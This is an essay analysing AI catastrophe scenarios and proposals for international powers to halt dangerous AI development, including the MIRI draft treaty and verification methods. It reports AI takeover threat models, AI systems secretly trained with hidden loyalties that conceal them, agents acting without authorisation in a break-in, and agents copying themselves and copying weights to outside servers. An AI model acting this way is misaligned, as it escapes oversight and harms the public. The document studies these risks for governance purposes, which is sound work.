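People who seize power illegally have always needed help, and the helpers can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many soldiers carried out their orders reluctantly, and legislators got inside and voted against the decree within about three hours.

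In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They describe three routes. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to a particular person, and the systems could hide that loyalty after the army or civil service adopted them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. These routes can be combined, and all of them work even if the AI does exactly what the people controlling it intend.

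A failed attempt to seize power using AI, or an inspection that found a hidden loyalty in an AI system, would give institutions a clear warning. But a well-prepared group might not fail, and its preparations could look like ordinary government business. Buying military robots and giving a president's office better software are legal, and emergency decrees often are too. Citizens might recognise the pattern only when they tried to resist and found that robots had replaced the soldiers who could have refused orders.

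International bodies also need governments' consent to grow, so if the plotters run one of the most powerful governments, they can block any new authority that would threaten them.

The size of the country also matters. An AI-assisted coup in a small state would be terrible for its citizens, but other governments would survive and might agree on rules for military AI, though some rulers would learn that the method works. If the coup happened in a country that led the world in AI, the new rulers might be able to dominate everyone else. Institutions would need the powers to prevent such a coup before it happened, unless armies and AI companies still needed the willing cooperation of many people.

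### War provoked by a race

A race to build advanced AI could lead to war if one government believed its rival would soon be too strong to resist. International relations scholars have long used this reasoning to explain preventive wars. Suppose two governments dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. The government that is behind in AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning now but expects only a 10 per cent chance in two years.

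Fighting now is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the government that is falling behind. In two years its rival would expect 90 − 20 = 70 from a war, so it would concede at most 30 to avoid one. The government that is falling behind therefore does better by attacking now. Both governments would prefer a permanent equal split, which would give each of them 50, because an immediate war is worth only 40 to one and 20 to the other. However, the rival cannot credibly promise to honour that deal once it has become stronger.

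The weaker government could start a war because it wrongly believes that its rival's lead will be decisive, even if the AI it fears would never have worked. The war might begin with sabotage of a data centre, which the attacker could disguise as a fire or a criminal hack, and then escalate through retaliation. If both sides have nuclear weapons, the escalation could end in a nuclear exchange that destroys the governments that needed to learn from the earlier attacks.

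Governments have learned from a crisis that stopped in time. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Both governments understood the danger, and the ten months they took to respond were soon enough. By June 1963 they had agreed on a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests.

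An AI standoff could have a similar effect if it happened while the balance of power was still shifting slowly. In the example above, any agreement has to take effect well within two years, because the incentive to attack gets stronger as the last good opportunity to do so approaches. Governments might also respond to a scare by racing harder. Institutional growth would be enough here only if it were very quick, and even that is disputed. Convincing evidence that a lead in AI would not bring lasting military dominance would give institutions much more time.

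### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Most of the worst cases discussed so far have a recognisable moment of failure, such as a takeover or a nuclear exchange. Kasirzadeh calls the usual view of AI catastrophe the decisive hypothesis, under which an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or permanently reduces what humanity could achieve. Ord likewise describes catastrophes in general as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

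Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions interact and weaken society over years, until one more event causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it becomes a catastrophe.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local harm |
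| Spread | Through nearly every part of society at once | Along particular links between sectors |
| Development | Rapid growth with no effective counterweight | Harms that add up and reinforce one another, with partial recoveries |
| Suitable oversight | Centralised control of advanced AI development | Many bodies watching different sectors and sharing data |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040, in which no AI system plans the catastrophe. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and hackers break in through household devices. Governments watch everyone, so citizens trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, false stories prevent governments from restoring order, and regional conflicts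 grow into larger wars.

In a healthier society, the same cyberattack might have caused a month of disruption and led to a new law. Years of smaller harms have made this society more vulnerable, which the cascade formula represents as a higher *m*.

| Further failures caused by each failure (*m*) | Total failures from one initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
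| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | No limit on average |

An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 is easy to miss, but an equal increase from 0.9 to 1.0 can turn an accident into a collapse. Institutions that grow only in response to crises do badly under these conditions. For years no incident is severe enough to force governments to act, and the first one that is may also destroy their ability to do so. A cyberattack can therefore change from a risk that gradual strengthening can handle to one that requires powers to be in place beforehand, even though neither the attackers nor their tools have improved.

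One objection is that civilisations have collapsed many times without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but not that recovery would fail, and most economies recovered fairly quickly. The claim that a collapse would be permanent is the weakest part of the hypothesis.

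Another objection is that nobody can keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with thresholds that prompt action, but leaves open how to set them. One useful measure is the average size of a cascade, from which *m* can be calculated in the simple model. If cascades used to average two failures, including the first, and now average five, *m* has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. A modest international body could collect such figures without the power to inspect or shut down AI systems. But it would have to record how far each incident spread, since a count of incidents alone would miss the change.

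### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a collapse or even a final trigger. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears and people lose much of their influence.

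Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and most of the rest of the economy is organised around what people with wages want to buy. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster. Managers may therefore hand decisions to AI to avoid falling behind, even if none of them wants the final result.

Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they need little tax from them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position, and it could also have automated police that never refused an order. Culture could drift too, as AI systems produced more of what people read and watch and became many people's closest companions.

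People might not notice their disempowerment, because their lives could be improving. Suppose pay for human work starts at 60 per cent of the economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent a year. After twenty years, pay has risen by about 80 per cent, but its share of the economy has fallen to 16 per cent. Pay rose every year, so there was no crisis that might have prompted a government to call an emergency summit. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which might come later, people compete with AI systems for land and energy and cannot afford basic necessities.

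The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people no longer go hungry, but they rely on a government that doesn't need them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains more control over what they think. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process may "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds no single agent or defining event in gradual loss of control, and concludes that much of the work of addressing it would be managing how society uses AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

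In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would be so passive. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict before or during the spread of AI, perhaps set off by the expectation alone of what is coming.

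This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would notice, because people can tell when their own profession is disappearing. It is weaker against the argument from competition. If one country protects human work and its rivals do not, the rivals may become richer and better armed, leaving the protesters with a victory only in the weaker country. Resistance would have to succeed in most of the powerful countries at about the same time, and an international body could help with that.

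### Growth without a disaster

Accumulative harms leave institutions more time to respond than a takeover does, but may never produce the crisis that usually makes governments act. The World Internet Conference sensibly advises monitoring such harms and adjusting early, but doesn't explain why governments would adjust without an emergency.

One possible trigger for strengthening rules is a scheduled review. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess its controls at least every four years. They can tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. If they cannot all agree, they can decide by vote, and the decision binds every member. Governments made the limits much stricter in 1990 and again in 1992. The discovery of the ozone hole had helped them agree on the original treaty, but they did not need another such discovery each time they strengthened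 it.

A treaty could also require members to meet, or bring new duties into force, when a measurement passes an agreed level. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how far courts and security services rely on them. The levels would be partly arbitrary, and companies would find ways to stay just below them. But negotiators could set them now, while no government knows exactly how much it stands to lose.

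A political movement like the one Jedlička expects, or trade, could also start the process. Trade led the IAEA to extend its safeguards to large reactors in the 1960s.

None of these triggers will work indefinitely. According to Kulveit and colleagues, restrictions on AI usually mean giving up something valuable, so the pressure to evade them grows as AI improves. Citizens can push a government into an agreement while it still needs their work and taxes, but later they may have nothing to bargain with. Gradual strengthening can counter gradual disempowerment if it starts early, but no event will mark when it is too late.

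### The risks compared

A risk's name is only a rough guide to how institutions should prepare for it. In their pilot, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues found that scenarios within one class of threat varied as much as the classes did from each other. The table therefore separates mild and severe biological attacks, and its verdicts apply only to the scenarios described above. "Contested" means that informed people could reasonably reject the verdict on present evidence.

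| Risk | Likely first event | Conditions met | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack or cascading failure | Blackout or market crash lasting hours or days | All four | Gradual growth suffices | Evidence that each failure now causes about one more |
| Accidents with AI agents | Deleted data or an unauthorised break-in | Survival, time and resemblance; recognition contested | Gradual growth suffices | Dependence on one model that could fail everywhere at once |
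| Contained outbreak | Small cluster of unexplained cases | Survival, time and resemblance; recognition contested | Gradual growth suffices | A pathogen that each patient passes to more than one person |
| Engineered pandemic | Outbreaks in several cities | Recognition of the disease, perhaps not its source; survival contested | Powers needed beforehand (contested) | Proof that laboratory skills still stop nearly all attackers who use AI |
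| Takeover during an intelligence explosion | The takeover itself, or a failed attempt by a weaker system | None reliably (contested) | Powers needed beforehand (contested) | Several failed attempts, and no acceleration after AI automates research |
| Seizure of power in a leading AI state | Failed coup or discovery of a hidden loyalty | Survival and time only if the attempt fails; recognition contested | Powers needed beforehand | Armies and AI companies that still need many people's cooperation |
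| War provoked by an AI race | Armed standoff or sabotage of a data centre | Recognition usually; survival, time and resemblance contested | Growth suffices only if very quick (contested) | Evidence that a lead in AI does not bring lasting military dominance |
| Accumulative collapse | Many moderate incidents | Survival and time until society becomes fragile; recognition contested | Gradual growth suffices if something other than a disaster starts it (contested) | Measurements showing that society is already close to the threshold |
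| Gradual disempowerment | Nothing that stands out | Survival, and time for now; recognition contested | Gradual growth suffices if something other than a disaster starts it (contested) | Signs that governments no longer need their citizens' work and taxes |

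## What powers would be needed beforehand, and whether they can be had

If a failure could leave nobody able to respond, the powers to prevent it have to exist before it happens. People who accept this still disagree about which powers are needed and whether any government would grant them without a disaster to justify them.

### What counts as adequate

The best test of a set of powers is what the people who hold them can do. Four abilities matter.

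Institutions have to know where large training runs are taking place, which models have dangerous abilities, and when something has gone wrong inside a company. In 2026, 68 days passed between the first unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents and the alert that exposed it, and a legal right to shut the agents down would have been useless during that time.

Institutions with these powers have to decide quickly, without asking every state to consent again. A treaty that needs a new vote for each emergency is little better than no treaty, since even the fast treaty negotiations after Chernobyl took five months.

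Institutions have to be able to stop or slow AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, on inference (running a finished model) and on post-training (training an existing model further). One kind cannot replace another. A ban on large training runs, for example, would not restrict a dangerous model that already exists.

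Finally, each state has to be able to verify that its rivals have stopped too, or the fear of cheating will soon end the halt.

Institutions have to detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible. If a runaway model could not be brought back under control after thirty days, and detecting it took forty days, a committee that could decide in an hour would not help.

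Legal authority, working technical means and actual use are separate things. Authority means that the law lets someone order a stop. Means are whatever makes the order effective, such as a tested way to cut power to a data centre. Both can exist for decades without being used, like a fire brigade in a town that has no fires, but neither achieves much alone. Before 1991 the IAEA had the authority to inspect undeclared sites but lacked the intelligence to know where to look. An electricity company could cut off a data centre today, but it would want a legal order first.

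The US government already has all three in one narrow area. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Officials did this without a new treaty and with few published rules. However, they controlled only who could use finished models. Stopping a company from training a model or using it internally would go much further.

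### Why the powers have to come before the model

A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that governments should aim to stop dangerous training, because inspectors can find a huge data centre much more easily than they can watch every small cluster that might run a stolen copy.

A company might delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a foreign government. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training leaves copies on many different chips.

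Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Four are reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept verification. Six would be hard to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The other five are almost impossible to reverse: more efficient algorithms, new ways of building AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can sustain themselves without people.

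These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that politicians can change their minds, while most of the technical losses are hard or impossible to undo. A government that waits for the political will to act may therefore no longer have the means by the time it does. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments may recognise one only after passing it.

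### An off switch and a draft treaty

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the capacity for a global halt an "Off Switch". It consists of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want governments to use the switch eventually, but for now they ask only that governments build it.

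The switch could have several levels, so that a criminal's misuse of one model need not lead to a worldwide shutdown. A halt might begin with an emergency response to a particular system, continue as a pause of months or years while governments work out a more durable arrangement, and end as a long moratorium. Barnett and Scher leave much of the design open. They list roughly 400 research questions, including who should control the switch and how many false alarms would be tolerable. They also ask what the smallest useful version would be, and suggest one that operates only inside the United States.

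The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, answers many of these questions. Its main restrictions would apply from the start rather than only in an emergency. It measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations used.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
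| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The ban would therefore begin at less than a tenth of the computing used to train models that people already had access to. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

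The chip limit makes the training limit harder to evade. A cluster of sixteen H100s, small enough to escape monitoring, would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at peak efficiency, so it would need two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴. The lower threshold of 10²² would be much easier to evade, because the same cluster could reach it in about a week.

Better algorithms would weaken both limits. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, something that takes 10²⁴ operations now will take 10²² in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60, and at 60 the same hundredfold drop would take less than fourteen months. The treaty therefore also restricts research, which is probably its most controversial part. Enforcement would include interviewing researchers, and those with the relevant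 skills may number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, and a technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. The Council could act only if both countries agreed, but a disagreement would block training under some rules and allow it under others. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so it would not start if they disagreed. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten the limits immediately, but unless both governments approved the change, it would lapse after thirty days and companies could carry on under the old limits.

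The treaty therefore allows quick decisions, but makes it much easier to keep existing limits than to add new ones. It relies on short-notice inspections and sanctions for enforcement and, as a last resort, permits cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A country must give twelve months' notice to leave.

The treaty's drafters believe it would have been technically sufficient had governments adopted it in 2025, but admit that the political will did not exist. MIRI therefore describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, then test ways of verifying limits, and only then accept the limits. Even the most ambitious proposal thus starts small, but its steps would follow a plan, and MIRI thinks a crisis is only one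 of several things that might speed them up.

### Tools for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures at first, and the software developer Simon Willison puts the count at 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

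The statement's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. As Nolan explains, a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the signatories want a neutral party that can hold everyone to the same rules and verify any slowdown.

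It is significant that so many of the people these tools would restrain are asking for them. But their request specifies no threshold, authority or trigger. Companies can already stop their own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a company cannot prove to its competitors that it has stopped, or make them stop too.

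The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, discussed the statement in a 2026 report. The report treats pacing as a conditional plan, in which the government and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under this plan, progress might still be much faster than it is today.

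IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures that would be worthwhile even if the risks turned out to be small. They include compulsory incident reports, at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre, screening of DNA orders, and guidelines developed jointly with China. These measures would improve monitoring and verification but leave decisions and enforcement for later, and none would give anyone the power to stop a training run.

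IFP adds most on verification. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which could indicate what kind of work it is doing. A trusted AI inspector could read confidential files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the computing jobs a company had declared. If 1 per cent of the jobs broke the rules and a rerun always revealed it, rerunning 300 would catch at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. These checks only work for data centres that the inspectors know about, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones.

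None of these methods is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world are working on them. In a 2025 assessment, Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres, stationing monitors there or imposing controls on a whole site, but found that location tracking and usage limits built into the chips lacked even working prototypes. The technology therefore allows a crude stop now, but not a selective one that would halt dangerous training and leave a hospital's software running. Governments will be more reluctant to threaten a shutdown that also hits ordinary users.

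### Which failures each proposal would cover

The proposals deal with different parts of the problem. The table covers the four risks that seemed most likely to need powers in advance or a very quick response.

| Failure | Off Switch | Draft treaty | *Pacing the Frontier* | IFP's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover during an intelligence explosion | Yes, if governments use it before the system spreads | Yes, while dangerous training still needs large clusters | Only if the tools lead to a binding limit | More warning, but no power to stop |
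| Seizure of power in a leading AI state | Partly, if other states share control of the switch | Partly, by keeping stronger AI from everyone | Very little | Partly, by revealing what companies use internally |
| Engineered pandemic | Partly, for models whose weights have not leaked | Partly, for future models | Very little | Partly, through DNA screening and early detection |
| War provoked by an AI race | Partly, if rivals trust the verification | Partly, though the treaty permits attacks on violators | Partly, if China takes part | Unclear |

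None of these proposals reliably covers a dangerous system that has already spread beyond large data centres. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and copy themselves across networks. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing such a system's hardware and having cloud and payment companies check their customers' identities. Beyond that, the options include shutting down parts of the electricity grid or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether even these would work. The powers adequate for this kind of failure are therefore almost entirely preventive.

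A shutdown switch may not prevent a coup if the plotters run the government that hosts the data centres, because they would also control the police who guard the switch. Foreign inspectors might notice an unusual training run and raise the alarm, but they could not easily stop the run.

The entry for IFP and war is "unclear" because some of its measures could make war less likely and others more likely. Dialogue and verification should make a preventive attack less tempting. But IFP also aims to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to perhaps more than two years, partly to give the United States time to be careful. China might see that period as its last chance to act before it falls too far behind.

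### Would governments agree before a disaster?

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that meaningful international agreement in advance is nearly impossible, largely for the reasons Wilkinson and colleagues give, but also because governments disagree about how important AI is.

Even an ideal agreement might fail if the politics of AI change while it is being negotiated. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products. When AI became a major political subject, national leaders reopened compromises that officials had spent years reaching, and the law nearly failed. Treaty talks that began with deepfakes and jobs could break down in the same way once governments started thinking about weapons.

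Leicht expects governments to act at last-minute summits after something has gone wrong, and wants experts to have narrow proposals ready "in the drawer". This resembles the Chatham House strategy and has the same limit, because preparing a proposal does not give anyone authority.

Leicht's own examples do not show that governments need a disaster first. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended an arms race because Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran imposed limits and inspections before Iran had a bomb. In both cases the governments' interests had aligned. A disaster can align interests, but so can expense or fear of a danger that people already understand.

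Some people who worry about AI reply that governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. A rogue AI would threaten politicians personally, so once they grasped the danger they should treat it as seriously as a possible war.

Scientists quickly convinced governments that nuclear weapons would be extremely powerful, but the governments responded by building them. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union insisted that the Americans destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, was far weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. Governments had understood the danger and seen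 two cities destroyed, but they still did not create adequate powers. Politicians who come to believe that AI is extremely powerful may likewise decide that they must have it first.

Axios reports that the US Treasury's position in September 2026 was "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause". This is an argument against pausing unilaterally. Taken at face value, it also supports developing verification, since the objection would no longer apply if each country could see that the other had paused. IFP suggests using the September 2026 US–China dialogue on AI risks to start discussing how verification might work.

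Stopping alone would also be of some use. The draft treaty paper estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and IFP puts the lead at about eight months. That is just long enough for a negotiation as quick as the one after Chernobyl, but far too short for one that takes six years, as the one after Iraq did.

### Rules for the wrong danger

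Governments that grant powers early have to guess what they will need them for. The draft treaty is based on the guess that dangerous AI will come from large training runs. That was a good guess in 2025, but models can also become more capable by working on a problem for longer, and a new method might need far fewer chips. Inspectors could then be monitoring the wrong sites.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a central body can save effort and carry more political weight, but may be slow and brittle. If its founders choose a poor structure, states may be stuck with it, which could be worse than several overlapping bodies that can each adapt.

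The draft treaty is designed to avoid this. Its technical body could update definitions, and members would review the whole agreement every three years. Limiting the Council to two countries also makes decisions easier. If each member has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, independently of the others, two members both agree 81 per cent of the time and ten all agree only 35 per cent of the time. But a two-member Council also makes the treaty depend on a single relationship. A crisis over Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could paralyse the treaty when both governments were most tempted to race.

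Defining powers by function is safer than defining them by technical thresholds. The authority to stop a named data centre for thirty days is useful whether the danger is a new training method, a stolen model or a cyberattack in progress, but a threshold of 10²⁴ operations helps only while the number of operations is a good guide to danger. Governments could write the authority into the treaty and put the thresholds in an annex that is easier to change. They would also need other agencies, since one that watches data centres is poorly placed to watch for new diseases.

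### Abuse and false alarms

Many people would want to control an organisation that can stop AI anywhere. A government could use it to cripple foreign competitors, or a ruling group could use it to stop everyone's AI except its own. Barnett and Scher add that hackers or a misaligned AI system might take control of the shutdown mechanism. The draft treaty would also create records of where chips are and what researchers are doing, which an authoritarian government would want.

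The paper responds that the current path is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. It proposes shared control, narrow authority and openness as safeguards.

This is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. It is less persuasive to others, because the surveillance would be certain and the benefit speculative. However, the power to shut down AI systems is much less dangerous than the power to use them, since officials who can only switch off a data centre cannot use its models to run a police state. The main danger is that officials would use this power selectively, so the rules should bind every member equally, and an order against one company should automatically prompt a review of whether its rivals are doing the same thing.

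False alarms are harder to avoid because disasters of this kind are rare. Suppose a dangerous system appears in one year out of a hundred, and a test detects it 90 per cent of the time but gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe years. Then only about one alarm in twelve is real. If stopping after an alarm always prevented the disaster, it would be worthwhile only when the disaster would do at least twelve times as much harm as the stop.

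Briefly stopping one training run easily passes that test if the alternative might be a takeover. Companies save their progress during training, so they can usually resume where they left off and mainly lose time. A worldwide shutdown that cut off ordinary services for months would need much better evidence. If a second, independent test of the same quality also gave an alarm, the chance that the danger was real would rise to 45 per cent. This is a strong reason to have several levels of response, starting with one that does little harm and that officials can order on weak evidence.

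Frequent false alarms would still do damage, because companies would lobby against the organisation and officials who had been embarrassed before might hesitate the next time. IFP also warns that if governments have prepared nothing, a frightened public could demand something crude, such as a ban on all new data centres.

### A small body with dormant powers

A small body with dormant powers is a middle option between a weak body that waits for a disaster and a treaty that halts development immediately. It would have few staff and modest daily duties, but its founding treaty would already let it order a temporary stop under defined conditions. Member states would have passed the laws and installed the equipment needed to carry out such an order in advance.

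Agreeing to these powers in advance would require less of governments than an immediate ban, since companies could carry on until someone invoked the powers. It also differs from having a draft ready, because states would already have consented. They would still argue fiercely about the trigger, knowing it might one day be used against them. But governments may find it easier to accept a rule while nobody knows whose data centre it will stop.

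A power that has gone unused for years may be hard to rely on, because invoking it looks like an accusation and nobody knows whether it will work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, using a power it had long neglected. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice "challenge inspections", which the draft AI treaty copies, but no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

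Stock exchanges have had more success. After the crash of 1987, American exchanges adopted rules that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount. The rules were not triggered between October 1997 and March 2020, when they stopped trading four times in ten days. They worked because the trigger was a number everybody could see, the exchanges controlled the machines, and no committee had to accuse anyone of wrongdoing first.

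AI has no single number as clear as a share index, but some triggers come fairly close and could automatically lead to a short stop. Examples are a model copying its weights to an outside server, an unreported training run above a threshold, or a company refusing to admit inspectors. People would have to judge whether a model is deceptive.

The voting rule matters as much as the trigger. If a stop needs every member's agreement, the country whose company is under suspicion can block it. The founders could instead let a stop stand for thirty days unless every member agrees to lift it. The World Trade Organization has applied the same principle to trade rulings since 1995. Its members can reject a ruling only if all of them agree, including the country that won.

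A government can get around such a rule, as the United States did at the trade organisation. It refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. The draft AI treaty has the same weakness, because both countries have to agree on the Director-General and either could leave the post empty by refusing. Having a deputy take over automatically would be a simple fix.

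### What has to work on the first day

Starting with a small body meets the objection to gradual growth only if that body could stop a decisive failure that came before any useful warning. Much of what the more ambitious proposals include could wait, but the body would need at least a basic version of each of the four functions from the start.

| Function | Working on the first day | Can come later |
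|---|---|---|
| See | A checked register of the largest data centres, advance notice of large training runs, and prompt reports of incidents during internal testing | Tracking of smaller clusters, and location devices in chips |
| Decide | An official and a deputy who can order a thirty-day stop without a new vote | A larger council and refined thresholds |
| Stop | National laws that oblige operators to obey, and a rehearsed shutdown procedure at every large site | Controls that stop training but leave ordinary services running |
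| Verify | American and Chinese inspectors, or instruments that both countries trust, at each other's largest sites | Methods that reveal less confidential information, and worldwide membership |

The United States and China would both have to belong to the body from the start, since without them it could not stop the most capable models. Other countries with large data centres would have to join soon after, because American and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. Restrictions on research could wait a little, but Barnett thinks some would be necessary for a halt lasting more than a few months.

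Regular drills would help keep the powers usable. Once a year, the official could order a company, without warning, to stop a training run at a real data centre, and inspectors could time how long it took. The company would lose a few hours of work, and inspectors would learn whether the order reached the right person and whether backup power came on and kept the chips running.

Such a body could probably deal with a takeover attempt that began during training in a declared data centre, if the monitors noticed it. It would be much weaker against a model whose weights had already leaked, a secret military project, or a coup by one of the two governments running the body. Those gaps are serious, but an organisation that only collected reports would have them too.

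In December 2026 no international body has any of the first-day powers in the table. The crude technical means are mostly within reach, and the main thing missing is authority that the United States and China would both accept. Domestic powers are easier to get. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. It thinks a government could enforce limits on its own companies through ordinary law, without new technology.

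Congress could begin by giving the government a way to find out about AI incidents. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. The government would still depend on the company to notice the incident first.
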